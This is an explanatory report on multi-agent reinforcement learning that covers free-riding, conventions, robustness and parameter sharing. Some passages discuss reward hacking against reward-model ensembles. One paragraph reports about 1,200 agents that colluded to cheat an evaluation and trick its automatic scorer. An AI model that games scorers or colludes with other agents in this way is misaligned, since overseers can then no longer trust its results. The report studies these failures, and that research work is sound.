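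For two-agent games with a finite number of actions and the same payoffs for both agents, Qu and colleagues prove a limit on free-riding, which they measure as the difference between the two agents' average costs. In any equilibrium, this difference can't exceed √(C/τ), where τ is the level of risk aversion and C is a constant that depends on the game and the randomness bonus. Halving the limit therefore takes four times as much risk aversion. The theorem guarantees that enough risk aversion will reduce free-riding to any desired level above zero, but an engineer who doesn't know C can't use the theorem to choose τ.

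Strategically risk-averse policy optimisation trains each agent with a learned adversary that plays the partner's role while staying close to the partner's current policy. It was compared with ordinary independent training in a simplified cooking game, where the team earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, while each agent lost 0.2 for moving and 2 for colliding. Independent training always led to one agent avoiding movement while its partner did the work. With risk-averse training, both agents contributed, and they scored higher with both their training partners and unfamiliar ones. In a game of tag, the risk-averse agents did slightly worse in training, but their performance hardly changed with new teammates or a new opponent.

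They also trained pairs of small language models to debate mathematics problems for three rounds. Across six pairings of different models, the share of problems that both models answered correctly was 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points higher than with independent training, though only one gain exceeded five points. When the trained models debated an untrained model, their own accuracy was 1.6 to 8.4 points higher. The new method did better in all ten comparisons.

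These results show better teamwork, but the models may not have shared the work equally. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered 40.5% of problems correctly when debating the untrained model. When it debated a model with 4 billion parameters, both answered 87.3% correctly. The small model's accuracy therefore depended heavily on its partner, and a team can score highly even when one member does most of the reasoning.

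Qu and colleagues warn that too much risk aversion makes agents over-conservative. How much is too much depends on the task. In a variation on the working game where both agents must work to earn the shared reward, working is a gamble, while staying idle is safe. With a partner that works 95% of the time, working earns 0.55 on average, but at τ = 8 its risk-adjusted value falls slightly below zero, and the agent stops working (this report's calculation). Caution made cooperation less attractive in the stag hunt for the same reason. Risk aversion reduces free-riding in tasks where one agent can cover for another, but it can undermine cooperation in tasks that need every agent.

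### Errors in the score itself

Difference rewards and risk-averse training both rely on the team score, so neither helps if that score is wrong. A faulty reward is a shared cause of failure because it trains every agent towards the same mistake.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in simulated battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. During training, they reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode. Two learning algorithms, each trained on two maps, won 97% to 100% of their games with the correct reward. With the altered reward, none of the four teams won any of their 32 test games, and they destroyed almost no enemy units. Many of the agents learned to run away.

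The disturbance was more severe than 10% sounds, because it reversed the largest rewards. These came from damaging and killing enemies, so the agents were punished for doing what they were supposed to do. Errors spread at random over the same number of rewards might do much less damage. In a separate test, one agent trained to sabotage otherwise competent teammates did almost as much harm, reducing win rates to between 0% and 6%. But engineers can replace a single bad agent, while a faulty reward affects every agent on the team.

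For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A language model trained on this reward can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. Averaging the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) protects against errors that only some of them make.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members differed more. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models with further random seeds. On a summarisation task, they used the reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged the results. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the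 time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately.

All members of the ensemble still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely. The ensemble didn't prevent any of these changes because all its members gave the resulting text high scores.

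*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with several models acting as evaluators. The group gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator did, but training still collapsed at a late stage. The reward kept rising while the model's true accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. This experiment and those of Eisenstein and colleagues show that evaluators can share errors, but they trained one model at a time, so they don't show how a team of agents responds to those errors.

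*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The report covers about 1,200 OpenAI agents that helped each other cheat in an evaluation, including by trying to trick its automatic scorer. The agents shared their methods on a message board, so the case is not clear evidence that agents acting independently fail in the same way.

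Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why adding more evaluators has limited value. If J evaluators have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of five evaluators with independent errors reduces the variance to a fifth of a single evaluator's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of a single evaluator's, and adding more evaluators can't bring it below 0.5. A hundred such evaluators reduce the variance slightly less than two independent ones do.

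*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more optimistic but compatible with this result. It proves that gains from training carry over to the true reward if the training reward is close to it. Averaging across evaluators brings the two rewards closer by cancelling errors that differ between evaluators, but it leaves any error they all share.

Selection makes the remaining error more harmful. A system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest score favours answers whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors, this overstatement is on average at most √(2v × log K), where v is the variance of the averaged error in the simplest case. With 100 answers and a standard deviation of 1 for each evaluator's error, the upper limit is 3.0 for one evaluator, 1.4 for five independent evaluators and 2.4 for five with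 a correlation of 0.5 (calculated here from their formula).

Agreement between the evaluators can't reveal a shared error. Suppose three evaluators all give an answer 8 out of 10. The scores would be the same whether the answer deserves an 8 or deserves a 5 and all three overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that, without further assumptions, telling such cases apart requires some outside measure of quality.

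A single outside measure has its own errors. If it rates an answer too low by chance, all the evaluators appear to have rated it too high, so noise in the measure looks like an error the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact test of the answer and a separate evaluator. If the evaluators appear wrong against both measures, the error is more likely to be real, because both measures are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on the same answer.

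## Why teams trained together fail when one member changes

A team with an accurate reward and proper credit for each agent can still fail when a new agent replaces one of its members. Agents adapt to the teammates they train with, so a newcomer may have learned different habits. Many of these habits are conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions.

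### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they both pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Two agents that learn together settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1 when both agents choose the same one, and they earn 1 every time. Luck early in training determines which lever they settle on. Two agents from separately trained teams have a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they earn 0.11 on average. If both teams had settled on the tenth lever, any pairing would earn 0.9, but training for the highest team reward never favours that lever.

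All nine levers give the same reward, so the reward can't lead separate pairs to the same choice. A pair that uses lever 3 gets no information about whether other pairs use lever 3 or lever 7. Each pair keeps its lever, because an agent that briefly tries another one earns nothing and goes back. Replacing one agent therefore reduces the pair's reward by 89% on average.

Most tasks involve more than one convention. Suppose a team has settled ten separate questions, each with two equally good answers. A replacement from another training run has about a one in a thousand chance (1/2^10) of agreeing with the team on all ten. Some mismatches may be harmless, but the two language models described earlier usually failed because of a single mismatch, the opposite rules they had learned for making way for emergency vehicles.

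### Training with a relabelled partner

An agent's self-play score is the score it gets with the partners it trained with, and its cross-play score is the score it gets with partners from a separate training run. Hu and colleagues designed a method called other-play to raise cross-play scores. It relies on the symmetries of a task, which are ways of relabelling situations and actions without changing the rewards or the course of events. Swapping two of the levers that give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the lever that gives 0.9 is not, because it would change the rewards.

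Ordinary training maximises the reward of a pair of policies. Other-play maximises

the average, over all symmetries φ, of J(policy of agent 1, policy of agent 2 relabelled by φ)

where J is the average team reward. Suppose both agents always pull lever 3. Relabelling turns the partner's choice into a random one of the nine equal levers, so this policy scores 1/9. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so a policy of always pulling it scores 0.9. To put this into practice, the training program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the task in every episode, which prevents a pair from relying on a particular lever.

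Hu and colleagues prove that if the players have no shared labels and both designers use other-play, neither designer can gain by switching to another learning rule. The designers must still agree on the method and know the symmetries in advance. Some tasks also have several best solutions under other-play that don't work with each other.

Learning may also miss the best solution. By this report's calculation, the 0.9 lever earns more than the others under other-play only if the partner already pulls it more than 11% of the time. An agent that starts by choosing evenly among ten levers pulls it 10% of the time, so small average corrections would lead the agent away from it, as in the traps described earlier. Hu and colleagues found that their agents settled on the 0.9 lever in an experiment with 30 runs, so this trap can be avoided.

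### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can play a card, discard one, or give a hint about the colours or ranks in a partner's hand. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, and the highest possible score is 25.

Agents trained together can develop a private code for hints. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents can learn that hinting "blue" means "play your first card". Hinting "red" would have worked equally well, and a partner from another training run may have learned that code instead.

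Hu and colleagues trained 12 two-player agents with each of four methods, varying the network and the random seed. The four were a basic method, which was one of the best available at the time, and the same method with one or both of two additions. The first addition, other-play, relabelled the five colours at random. The second was an extra task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable.

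| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Basic method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Basic method with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Basic method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods' self-play scores are almost identical, but their cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Card prediction helped even without relabelling, because it encouraged agents to act on what a hint literally revealed.

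Other-play removed codes that depend on a particular colour, but not codes that treat all colours alike. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't change this code, and it still confuses a partner that hasn't learned it.

Twenty people from a board game club also played one game with an agent trained by the combined method and one with a strong agent trained by self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the combined-method agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and 15 of the 20 people scored higher with the combined-method agent. The sample was small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

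Adding a third player made coordination harder. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 when each player came from a different training run.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Agents trained in separate runs with an ordinary method can now coordinate very well in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) increased the entropy bonus, which Zhang and colleagues used to avoid traps. They report nearly perfect cross-play between random seeds, better than any earlier specialised method they compared.

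They explain the effect with a game that has three actions:

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent picks 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent picks 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play produces either a pair that always picks action 1 or a pair that always picks action 2. Each pair earns 2, but an agent from one pair earns −2 with an agent from the other. If the two conventions are equally common, a random pairing earns 0 on average, while action 3 earns 1 with any partner.

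A strong entropy bonus prevents the agents from committing to either convention. When an agent's partner picks actions 1 and 2 equally often, the rewards of 2 and −2 cancel, so action 3 has the highest average reward. With a bonus weight of 1.2, each agent picks action 3 about 44% of the time, and the pair earns 0.69 (calculated for this report). After training, the engineer can make each agent always take its most likely action, which raises the reward to 1.

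Forkel and colleagues prove that every task of this type has a threshold above which learning leads to the same policies from any starting point, provided the agents use tables of preferences and learning takes infinitely small, exact steps. Self-play and cross-play scores are then equal, but they can both be low. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus strong enough to make all runs agree produced extremely poor play, even when agents took their most likely actions.

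Most of this work compares runs of a single program. Separate companies would write their own programs, and agents trained by different programs might coordinate less well. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this for other-play in Yokai with 22 versions of the code, which differed in details such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. They discarded 11 versions that did badly even in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

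This result is encouraging for tests that vary only the random seed, but it covers only one game and one method. The same group wrote all the code, so the versions probably differed less than programs from separate companies would.

The previous section described risk-averse training as a way to limit free-riding. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method with changed and unfamiliar partners. The agents combine risk aversion with some randomness, which leaves a single equilibrium at each step. That equilibrium shifts only slightly when the agents' reward estimates change slightly. Without the risk aversion and randomness, a tiny error in the estimates can switch agents from one equilibrium to another.

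One test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and must divide the work without blocking each other. When the partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their reward. Agents without risk aversion kept less than 40%, although the two groups had earned similar rewards in self-play.

The same measure is misleading in another of their tests, a stag hunt on a grid. The most cautious agents kept nearly all of their reward when their partner misbehaved, but they had settled on the safer option and earned only about 20 in self-play, compared with about 60 for less cautious agents. An agent that keeps 40% of 60 earns 24, which is more than an agent that keeps all of 20 (this report's calculation).

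In Overcooked, the moderately risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as partners trained by a standard method. This compares the two members of a pair with each other, so it is weak evidence that the pair as a whole did well. Agents with some randomness but no risk aversion did about as well in cross-play as those trained by the standard method. The results of Forkel and colleagues may seem different because they used much more randomness than is usual.

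Other-play and strong randomness both avoid arbitrary choices, which doesn't help when no option stands out. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, two agents that hadn't trained together could do no better than match one time in ten. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes letting agents observe what their partner is attending to, so that they can agree on a choice during play. This works only if an agent can make that observation before it has to choose.

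### When one member malfunctions

A familiar member that starts to behave differently can do as much damage as a new one. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues tested this in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using StarCraft II battles with five units on each side. They reduced a team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% by manipulating what one of its units observed.

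Most of this damage occurred even when the same unit acted at random. The team then won 3.4% of its games, compared with 99.8% when the unit behaved normally. Guo and colleagues' experiment with a saboteur, described in the previous section, gave similar results.

These figures combine two effects. The team loses the work of one of its five units, and the other four may also respond badly to a teammate that behaves unlike any they met in training. An experimenter can separate the two by training another team with the faulty unit present. If that team also loses, the task needs five working units. If it wins, the original team lost because of how its other four units had learned to act.

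Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made a comparison of this kind with brief disturbances. They studied disturbances that affect one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid, and averaged the win rates over six StarCraft II scenarios:

| Disturbances during training | No disturbance in the test | Random disturbance | Targeted, one agent at a time | Coordinated, several agents |
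|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Targeted, one agent at a time | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Coordinated, several agents | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Without a disturbance, the four kinds of team perform similarly. Under the coordinated disturbance, the ordinary team's win rate falls to 39.4%, while the team trained for that disturbance wins 93.4% of the time. Both teams control the same units, so most of the ordinary team's losses come from what it learned rather than the difficulty of the task.

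Training against problems with one agent at a time gave little protection against the coordinated disturbance, because the teams had learned to rely on help from unaffected agents, and this disturbance affects those helpers too. Lee and colleagues' defence includes coordinated disturbances in training, which teaches the remaining agents to protect the affected ones and keeps the team from depending on any particular group. It also did best against the two simpler kinds of disturbance. However, each disturbance lasted only a few steps, so the results don't show how well the defence would work if an agent failed permanently.

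### Robustness to one disturbance is not robustness to another

The StarCraft II results suggest that training against one disturbance can help with others, but Lee and colleagues disturbed only the agents' actions in that comparison. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test, with 18 tasks in simulations of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids, all based on real machines or data.

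Researchers trained 34 versions of three learning algorithms on each task, changing one setting at a time, and repeated each run with five random seeds. By this report's calculation, that produced 3,060 trained teams. They tested each team in 27 ways, for 82,620 experiments in total.

One of the 27 tests had no disturbance. The others used 13 disturbances: six altered what the agents observed, six altered their actions, and one varied physical properties of the environment, such as mass. The changes to observations and actions were random, chosen to look worst at each step, or learned by an adversary, and they affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

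Li, Mao and colleagues measured performance during each disturbance, which they call "robustness", and after it, which they call "resilience". To test resilience, they removed the disturbance and started a new episode from the disturbed situation. A drone swarm might fly acceptably in a steady wind but fail to regain its formation after a gust, or the reverse.

Teams that did well without disturbances also tended to do well under mild ones. This relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe, so a high training score is poor evidence that a team can handle serious faults.

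Success against one kind of disturbance was also a poor guide to success against another. Li, Mao and colleagues compared the results for every pair of disturbances and found much weaker correlations between disturbances to different targets (observations, actions or the environment) than between disturbances to the same target. They describe the three groups as uncorrelated, but their statistical test supports only the claim that correlations are lower between groups than within them. Correlations also seem lower between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them, but the evidence for this is weaker.

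Differences between the algorithms suggest one reason. Two of the three coped better with disturbed observations than with disturbed actions, while MADDPG did the reverse. MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, which gives them practice with teammates that don't do quite what they intended, but not with faulty sensors.

Given these findings, engineers should disturb observations, actions and the environment separately, and should test both a strong fault in one agent and a weak fault in all of them. Each test should use several levels of severity and continue after the fault ends. It should also include disturbances absent from training, because otherwise it measures only how well the team handles the disturbances it trained on.

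An average over all the tests can hide a serious weakness. A team that keeps all its reward under 12 disturbances and loses all of it under a thirteenth still averages 92% (this report's calculation). Researchers should report the worst result along with the average, and give actual scores as well as percentages retained.

Tests with unfamiliar partners are also necessary, because a team can cope with sensor noise and still rely on conventions that only its members know. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests agents with partners at three levels: those from the same training run, those from other runs of the same method, and those trained by other methods.

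Wolski and colleagues point out two statistical problems with such tests. Cross-play scores tend to cluster, because pairs either share a convention or don't, so a few runs can give a misleading average. The pairings are also not independent, since eight runs can form 28 pairs but one poor run appears in seven of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore estimate the margin of error using each run in only one pairing.

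Developers should also test teams during training. Li, Mao and colleagues found that robustness could keep changing after the ordinary score had levelled off. They recommend saving the version with the best combination of ordinary performance, robustness and resilience, instead of the last one. Because the test results determine which version is saved, the final assessment needs disturbances that weren't in those tests.

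### What the remedies protect against

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes methods that avoid arbitrary conventions, such as other-play, from methods that train an agent with a varied population of partners. Training with a varied population helps most when the agent has time to recognise what its partner is doing. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds, and each player sees the other's choice after every round. Each partner always pulls its own favourite among the nine equal levers. An agent can learn to copy its partner's last choice, which earns an average of 9.1 points out of 10 (calculated for this report).

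That skill depends on the partners in the population. If two such agents play each other and start on different levers, each copies the other, so they swap levers in every round and never match. On average they earn only 1.1 points. The population contained partners with fixed habits but none that adapted.

Training with a population of ordinary agents doesn't help in a single round of the lever game. If each member uses one of the nine equal levers, the 0.9 lever earns nothing, so no agent learns to pull it. An agent would learn to pull it only if at least 11% of the members already did, and the designer would have to add those members deliberately. Hu and colleagues found that training a population did not produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi, and noted that this approach was bound to fail in the lever game. Training varied partners also takes computation.

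Training with simulated faulty members protects against a different problem, a teammate that stops doing its part. A 2023 method treats this as a Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about each other's type, here whether a teammate is faulty. According to Li, Mao and colleagues, agents trained this way coped with faulty actions but remained vulnerable to faulty observations. They also describe agents that were trained to withstand small disturbances to the whole team but failed when a large disturbance affected one agent.

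Training with faults can also make a team perform worse when nothing goes wrong. In the StarCraft II comparison, one older method lowered the win rate in games without disturbances from 98.7% to 92.5%. The defence of Lee and colleagues did not lower it, but required extra computation to predict when a disturbance would do the most harm. Practice with faults also doesn't necessarily remove private codes, because team members can learn to cover for each other while using a code that a replacement doesn't know.

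More randomness during training is the simplest of these remedies because it doesn't require extra partners, a list of symmetries or a model of faults. It directly discourages arbitrary conventions and exposes agents to a wider range of situations. Li, Mao and colleagues found that stronger exploration improved both robustness and resilience for two of their three algorithms. For the third, MADDPG, the effect depended on the task, and heavy noise could push a well-trained team into situations it handled badly.

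The main drawback of randomness is that it removes useful conventions along with arbitrary ones. In the three-action game, agents that always work with the partners they trained with earn 2 by committing to action 1, but only 1 by making the choice that works with strangers. If a member is occasionally replaced by one from another run, and the two conventions are equally common, an established pair earns 2 on average and a newly mixed pair earns 0. Committing is therefore better as long as fewer than half of all games involve a mixed pair (this report's calculation). In the lever game, the cautious choice, the 0.9 lever, is better once more than about 11% of games involve a mixed pair, because giving up the convention reduces the reward by only a tenth.

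## One network for all agents, and how much difference between agents helps

Updating a network that all the agents share changes every agent's behaviour at once, whereas replacing a team member changes only one agent's. Parameter sharing is common because it speeds up learning, but it can also remove differences the team needs between its agents. Designers therefore have to decide how much difference to build in.

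### How one network learns from everyone

In a common form of parameter sharing, a single network takes an agent's observation and estimates the value of each action. After every step, each agent records its observation, action, reward and next observation in a shared store called a replay buffer. The training program draws a random batch of records, compares the network's estimates with what followed, and adjusts the network to reduce the errors. Every agent then uses the adjusted network to choose its next action.

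Because all the agents share one network, harmful learning reaches every agent as quickly as useful learning does, but engineers can correct every agent by correcting that network.

A shared network can go wrong when agents in different situations give it the same input. For example, suppose cooperating is worth 0.3 more than defecting in friendly neighbourhoods and 0.3 less in hostile ones, but the observation doesn't show which kind of neighbourhood an agent is in. If half the records come from each kind, the network learns that the two actions are equally good, which is wrong in both. Separate networks could fix this, and so could an extra input that identifies the neighbourhood.

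### Cooperation among 900 agents

Weng and Lee, in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents with one shared network on a 30-by-30 grid. At every step, each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. It receives these payoffs, where D sets how harsh the dilemma is:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
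|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −D |
| Agent defects | 1 + D | 0 |

Each agent's reward is its own average payoff from the four games, so the experiment studies a shared network without a shared reward. A team reward would remove the dilemma, because an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses D while its neighbours together gain 1 + D. The team's total therefore rises by 1 whatever the neighbours do (this report's calculation).

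The network's input is what the agent and each of its four neighbours did in the previous step. Agents explore by choosing almost at random when a setting called the temperature is high, and they nearly always take the action with the higher estimated value when it is low. The temperature falls gradually over 95,000 training steps. Learning then stops, and the experimenters measure the share of cooperative actions over another 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1.

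Weng and Lee varied both D, from 0.1 to 0.4, and the amount of exploration in training, and ran each combination with 30 random seeds. Cooperation fell smoothly as either increased. The decline with exploration looked much the same with 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with different network sizes and training algorithms.

With D at 0.25, the average gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. The estimates stayed within a normal range, and training settled instead of swinging or diverging. Weng and Lee therefore describe the result as a stable state with low cooperation, although they didn't disturb the trained agents to see whether learning would bring them back to it.

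The shrinking gap is hard to interpret. If an agent's neighbours don't react to what it does, defecting is worth D more than cooperating, so a network that had correctly learned to defect would show a gap of about 0.25. A gap near zero means either that the neighbours' reactions almost cancel the gain from defecting or that the network's estimates are wrong. A gap of zero also can't explain widespread defection, because an agent with equal estimates cooperates half the time. Even a gap of 0.1 in favour of defecting would leave cooperation at 27% at the temperature used for the measurements (calculations added here).

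### Is the shared network the cause?

Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to learn from agents whose experiences conflict. To test this, they split the agents at random into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. For each level of exploration, they then found the collapse threshold, the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a chosen level. With one network, the threshold fell steadily as exploration increased. With ten, it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered.

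However, the ten-network system cooperated far less to begin with. Weng and Lee therefore counted cooperation as collapsed below 15% for that system and below 55% for the single network, so a single-network system with 54% cooperation has collapsed while a ten-network system with 16% has not. Cooperation responded differently to exploration when the agents had ten networks, but a system that rarely cooperates has less room to get worse, so the comparison doesn't show that splitting the network protects cooperation.

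The lower starting level may even reflect a benefit of sharing. With one network, any shift towards cooperation immediately reaches an agent's neighbours, who then cooperate in return. With ten randomly assigned networks, only about 10% of an agent's neighbours share its network. Another possible explanation is that each network learns from a tenth as many agents. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it has no comparison with 900 separate networks.

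Weng and Lee also tried giving the single network extra information about the training process:

| Extra input | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Current temperature | Modest gains at low and medium exploration, but worse than the original network at high exploration |
| Training progress | Large gains in a narrow range of medium exploration, then a sharp fall |
| Both | Steady, with a slight rise as exploration increased |

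The paper's most informative result, the one with both inputs, counts against sharing a network as the root cause. All 900 agents still used one network, but cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. A shared network can apparently sustain cooperation if its inputs contain enough information.

The paper's more plausible explanation for the conflict is that the same five facts mean different things at different times. For example, four cooperating neighbours may be a sign of lasting cooperation or just a moment of random behaviour. Its other explanation, that agents are at different stages of learning, can't be right, because agents with the same network and temperature are always at the same stage. The paper's suggestion that one network lacks the capacity to represent so many different situations is unlikely, because five yes-or-no facts allow only 32 inputs, while the network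 has about 770 adjustable numbers (calculated from its description). Larger networks didn't prevent the decline either.

Incentives may matter more than Weng and Lee allow. They argue that incentives can't explain the decline because cooperation fell even when the payoffs stayed the same. But an agent gains from cooperating only if its neighbours respond to it, and neighbours that act at random don't respond, so defecting may be a sensible reaction to heavy exploration. Agents with separate networks might learn it too. A further test was meant to remove exploration from the final measurements, but it used a temperature of 1, which by the paper's formula makes choices more random than 0.1 does.

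Cooperation was nearly the same on the grid, in a clustered network and in a random network, but it stayed low at every level of exploration in a small-world network, where some links connect distant agents.

### Agents that differ only by a number

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) found zones of fragile coordination among agents described as independent learners. According to its methods section, these agents also share one network and one replay buffer, and differ only in an identifying number that each adds to its observation. The paper therefore doesn't provide the natural comparison, which would be with agents that learn separately.

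The agents move across a square grid towards a single goal, and a trial succeeds only if all of them reach it. On small, sparsely filled grids, they learned to succeed reliably, while on large or crowded grids they almost never did. On grids between these extremes, coordination repeatedly broke down and recovered during training. Performance improved smoothly with 16 agents on a grid 16 squares wide, but repeatedly rose and fell with 18 agents on a grid 24 squares wide.

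Yamaguchi attributes these swings to kernel drift, which means that the results of an agent's actions keep changing as its teammates learn.

The experiments cover 19 combinations of grid size and crowding, each with 50 random seeds. The boundaries between the zones are partly a matter of definition, because Yamaguchi drew them relative to the 60th percentile of the tested combinations, so adding more large grids would move them. The measure of success also gets stricter as the team grows, because every agent must reach the goal, as in the earlier example where everyone must comply. Even if each agent independently had a 99% chance of reaching the goal, the largest team, with 288 agents, would succeed only 6% of the time (this report's calculation), so a success rate near zero doesn't prove that coordination has broken down.

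Without the identifying numbers, success no longer depended on how crowded the grid was, and neither reliable coordination nor the fragile zone appeared. An identifying number lets a shared network treat agents differently, so they can take on different roles. In this experiment, the numbers seem to have been necessary for both the coordination and its fragility.

### Measuring and setting the difference between agents

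Giving each agent an identifying number allows agents to behave differently but doesn't control how much they differ. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) presents a way to set the amount of difference directly, using a measure called System Neural Diversity. This measure is the distance between two agents' responses to the same observation, averaged over many observations and all pairs of agents.

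If three robots respond to the same observation with pushes of 0, 0 and 3, the distances between them are 0, 3 and 3, and the diversity is 2. Pushes of 0, 1.5 and 3 also give a diversity of 2 (both examples are this report's own). Two robots in the first team behave identically, so one could replace the other, but no two in the second team behave alike. The teams might therefore cope very differently with a failure, even though their diversity is the same.

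To set the diversity, the method splits each agent's action into a part from a shared network and a part of its own:

action = shared part + (desired diversity / current diversity) × own part

Suppose the shared part is a push of 3 and two agents' own parts are −1 and +1, which gives a current diversity of 2. For a desired diversity of 0.5, the method multiplies the agents' own parts by a quarter, and the pushes become 2.75 and 3.25. The agents still learn from each other through the shared part, and the reward stays the same.

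In one test, two agents had to reach different goals but received the same observations. With a diversity of zero, both settled halfway between the goals. In another test, four agents that started from the same place had to collect four pieces of food. Identical agents travelled as a group from one piece to the next, while agents whose diversity was set to a high value each went to a different piece. Agents that were free to differ by any amount learned more slowly, and two of them sometimes still chased the same piece at the end of training.

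The most surprising result came from a game of tag, where two chasers that were free to differ reached a diversity of only 0.3 and just ran after their target. When Bettini and colleagues set the diversity to 0.6, the chasers learned to cut off escape routes and earned almost twice as much reward. The unconstrained chasers could have learned the same strategy but settled on a worse one, a problem much like the traps described earlier, and requiring a set amount of diversity prevented this.

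Teams can do worse when their agents differ too much or too little. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok's *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the method to simulated football. In one two-a-side version, teams set to a diversity of 0.2 did best, and those set to 0.1 or 0.5 did worse. Identical players tended to chase the ball together. In a five-a-side version with kicking, players that were free to differ became too different to share basic skills and failed to learn the game. In teams with a set diversity, one player became a goalkeeper, although all had identical bodies.

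The best diverse five-a-side team then played 10,000 matches against the best identical team, won 50.6% of them, and drew or lost the rest. Playing that many matches gives a precise measure of the difference between these two teams, but it doesn't show how other trained teams would compare, and the football experiments used only three training runs per setting.

The method's main weakness is that the designer has to choose the level of diversity. The best value was 0.2 in one version of two-a-side football and 0.75 in another, so a value that suits one task may not suit the next. Designers can search for a good value by training teams at several levels, but this takes more computation.

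### Which tasks reward specialists

The shape of the reward helps determine whether a team needs specialists. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study agents that divide a fixed amount of effort between several tasks. One formula combines the agents' efforts on each task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into a team reward. The paper compares the highest reward possible when all agents must divide their effort in the same way with the highest reward possible when they may divide it differently.

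Take two agents with one unit of effort each and two tasks, and suppose the team reward is the lower of the two task scores:

| How a task is scored | Reward if both agents split their effort evenly | Reward if each agent takes one task |
|---|---|---|
| By the largest effort of any agent | 0.5 | 1 |
| By the average effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By the smallest effort of any agent | 0.5 | 0 |

Specialising doubles the reward if one agent is enough to do a task well, makes no difference if only the average effort counts, and ruins the result if every task needs both agents.

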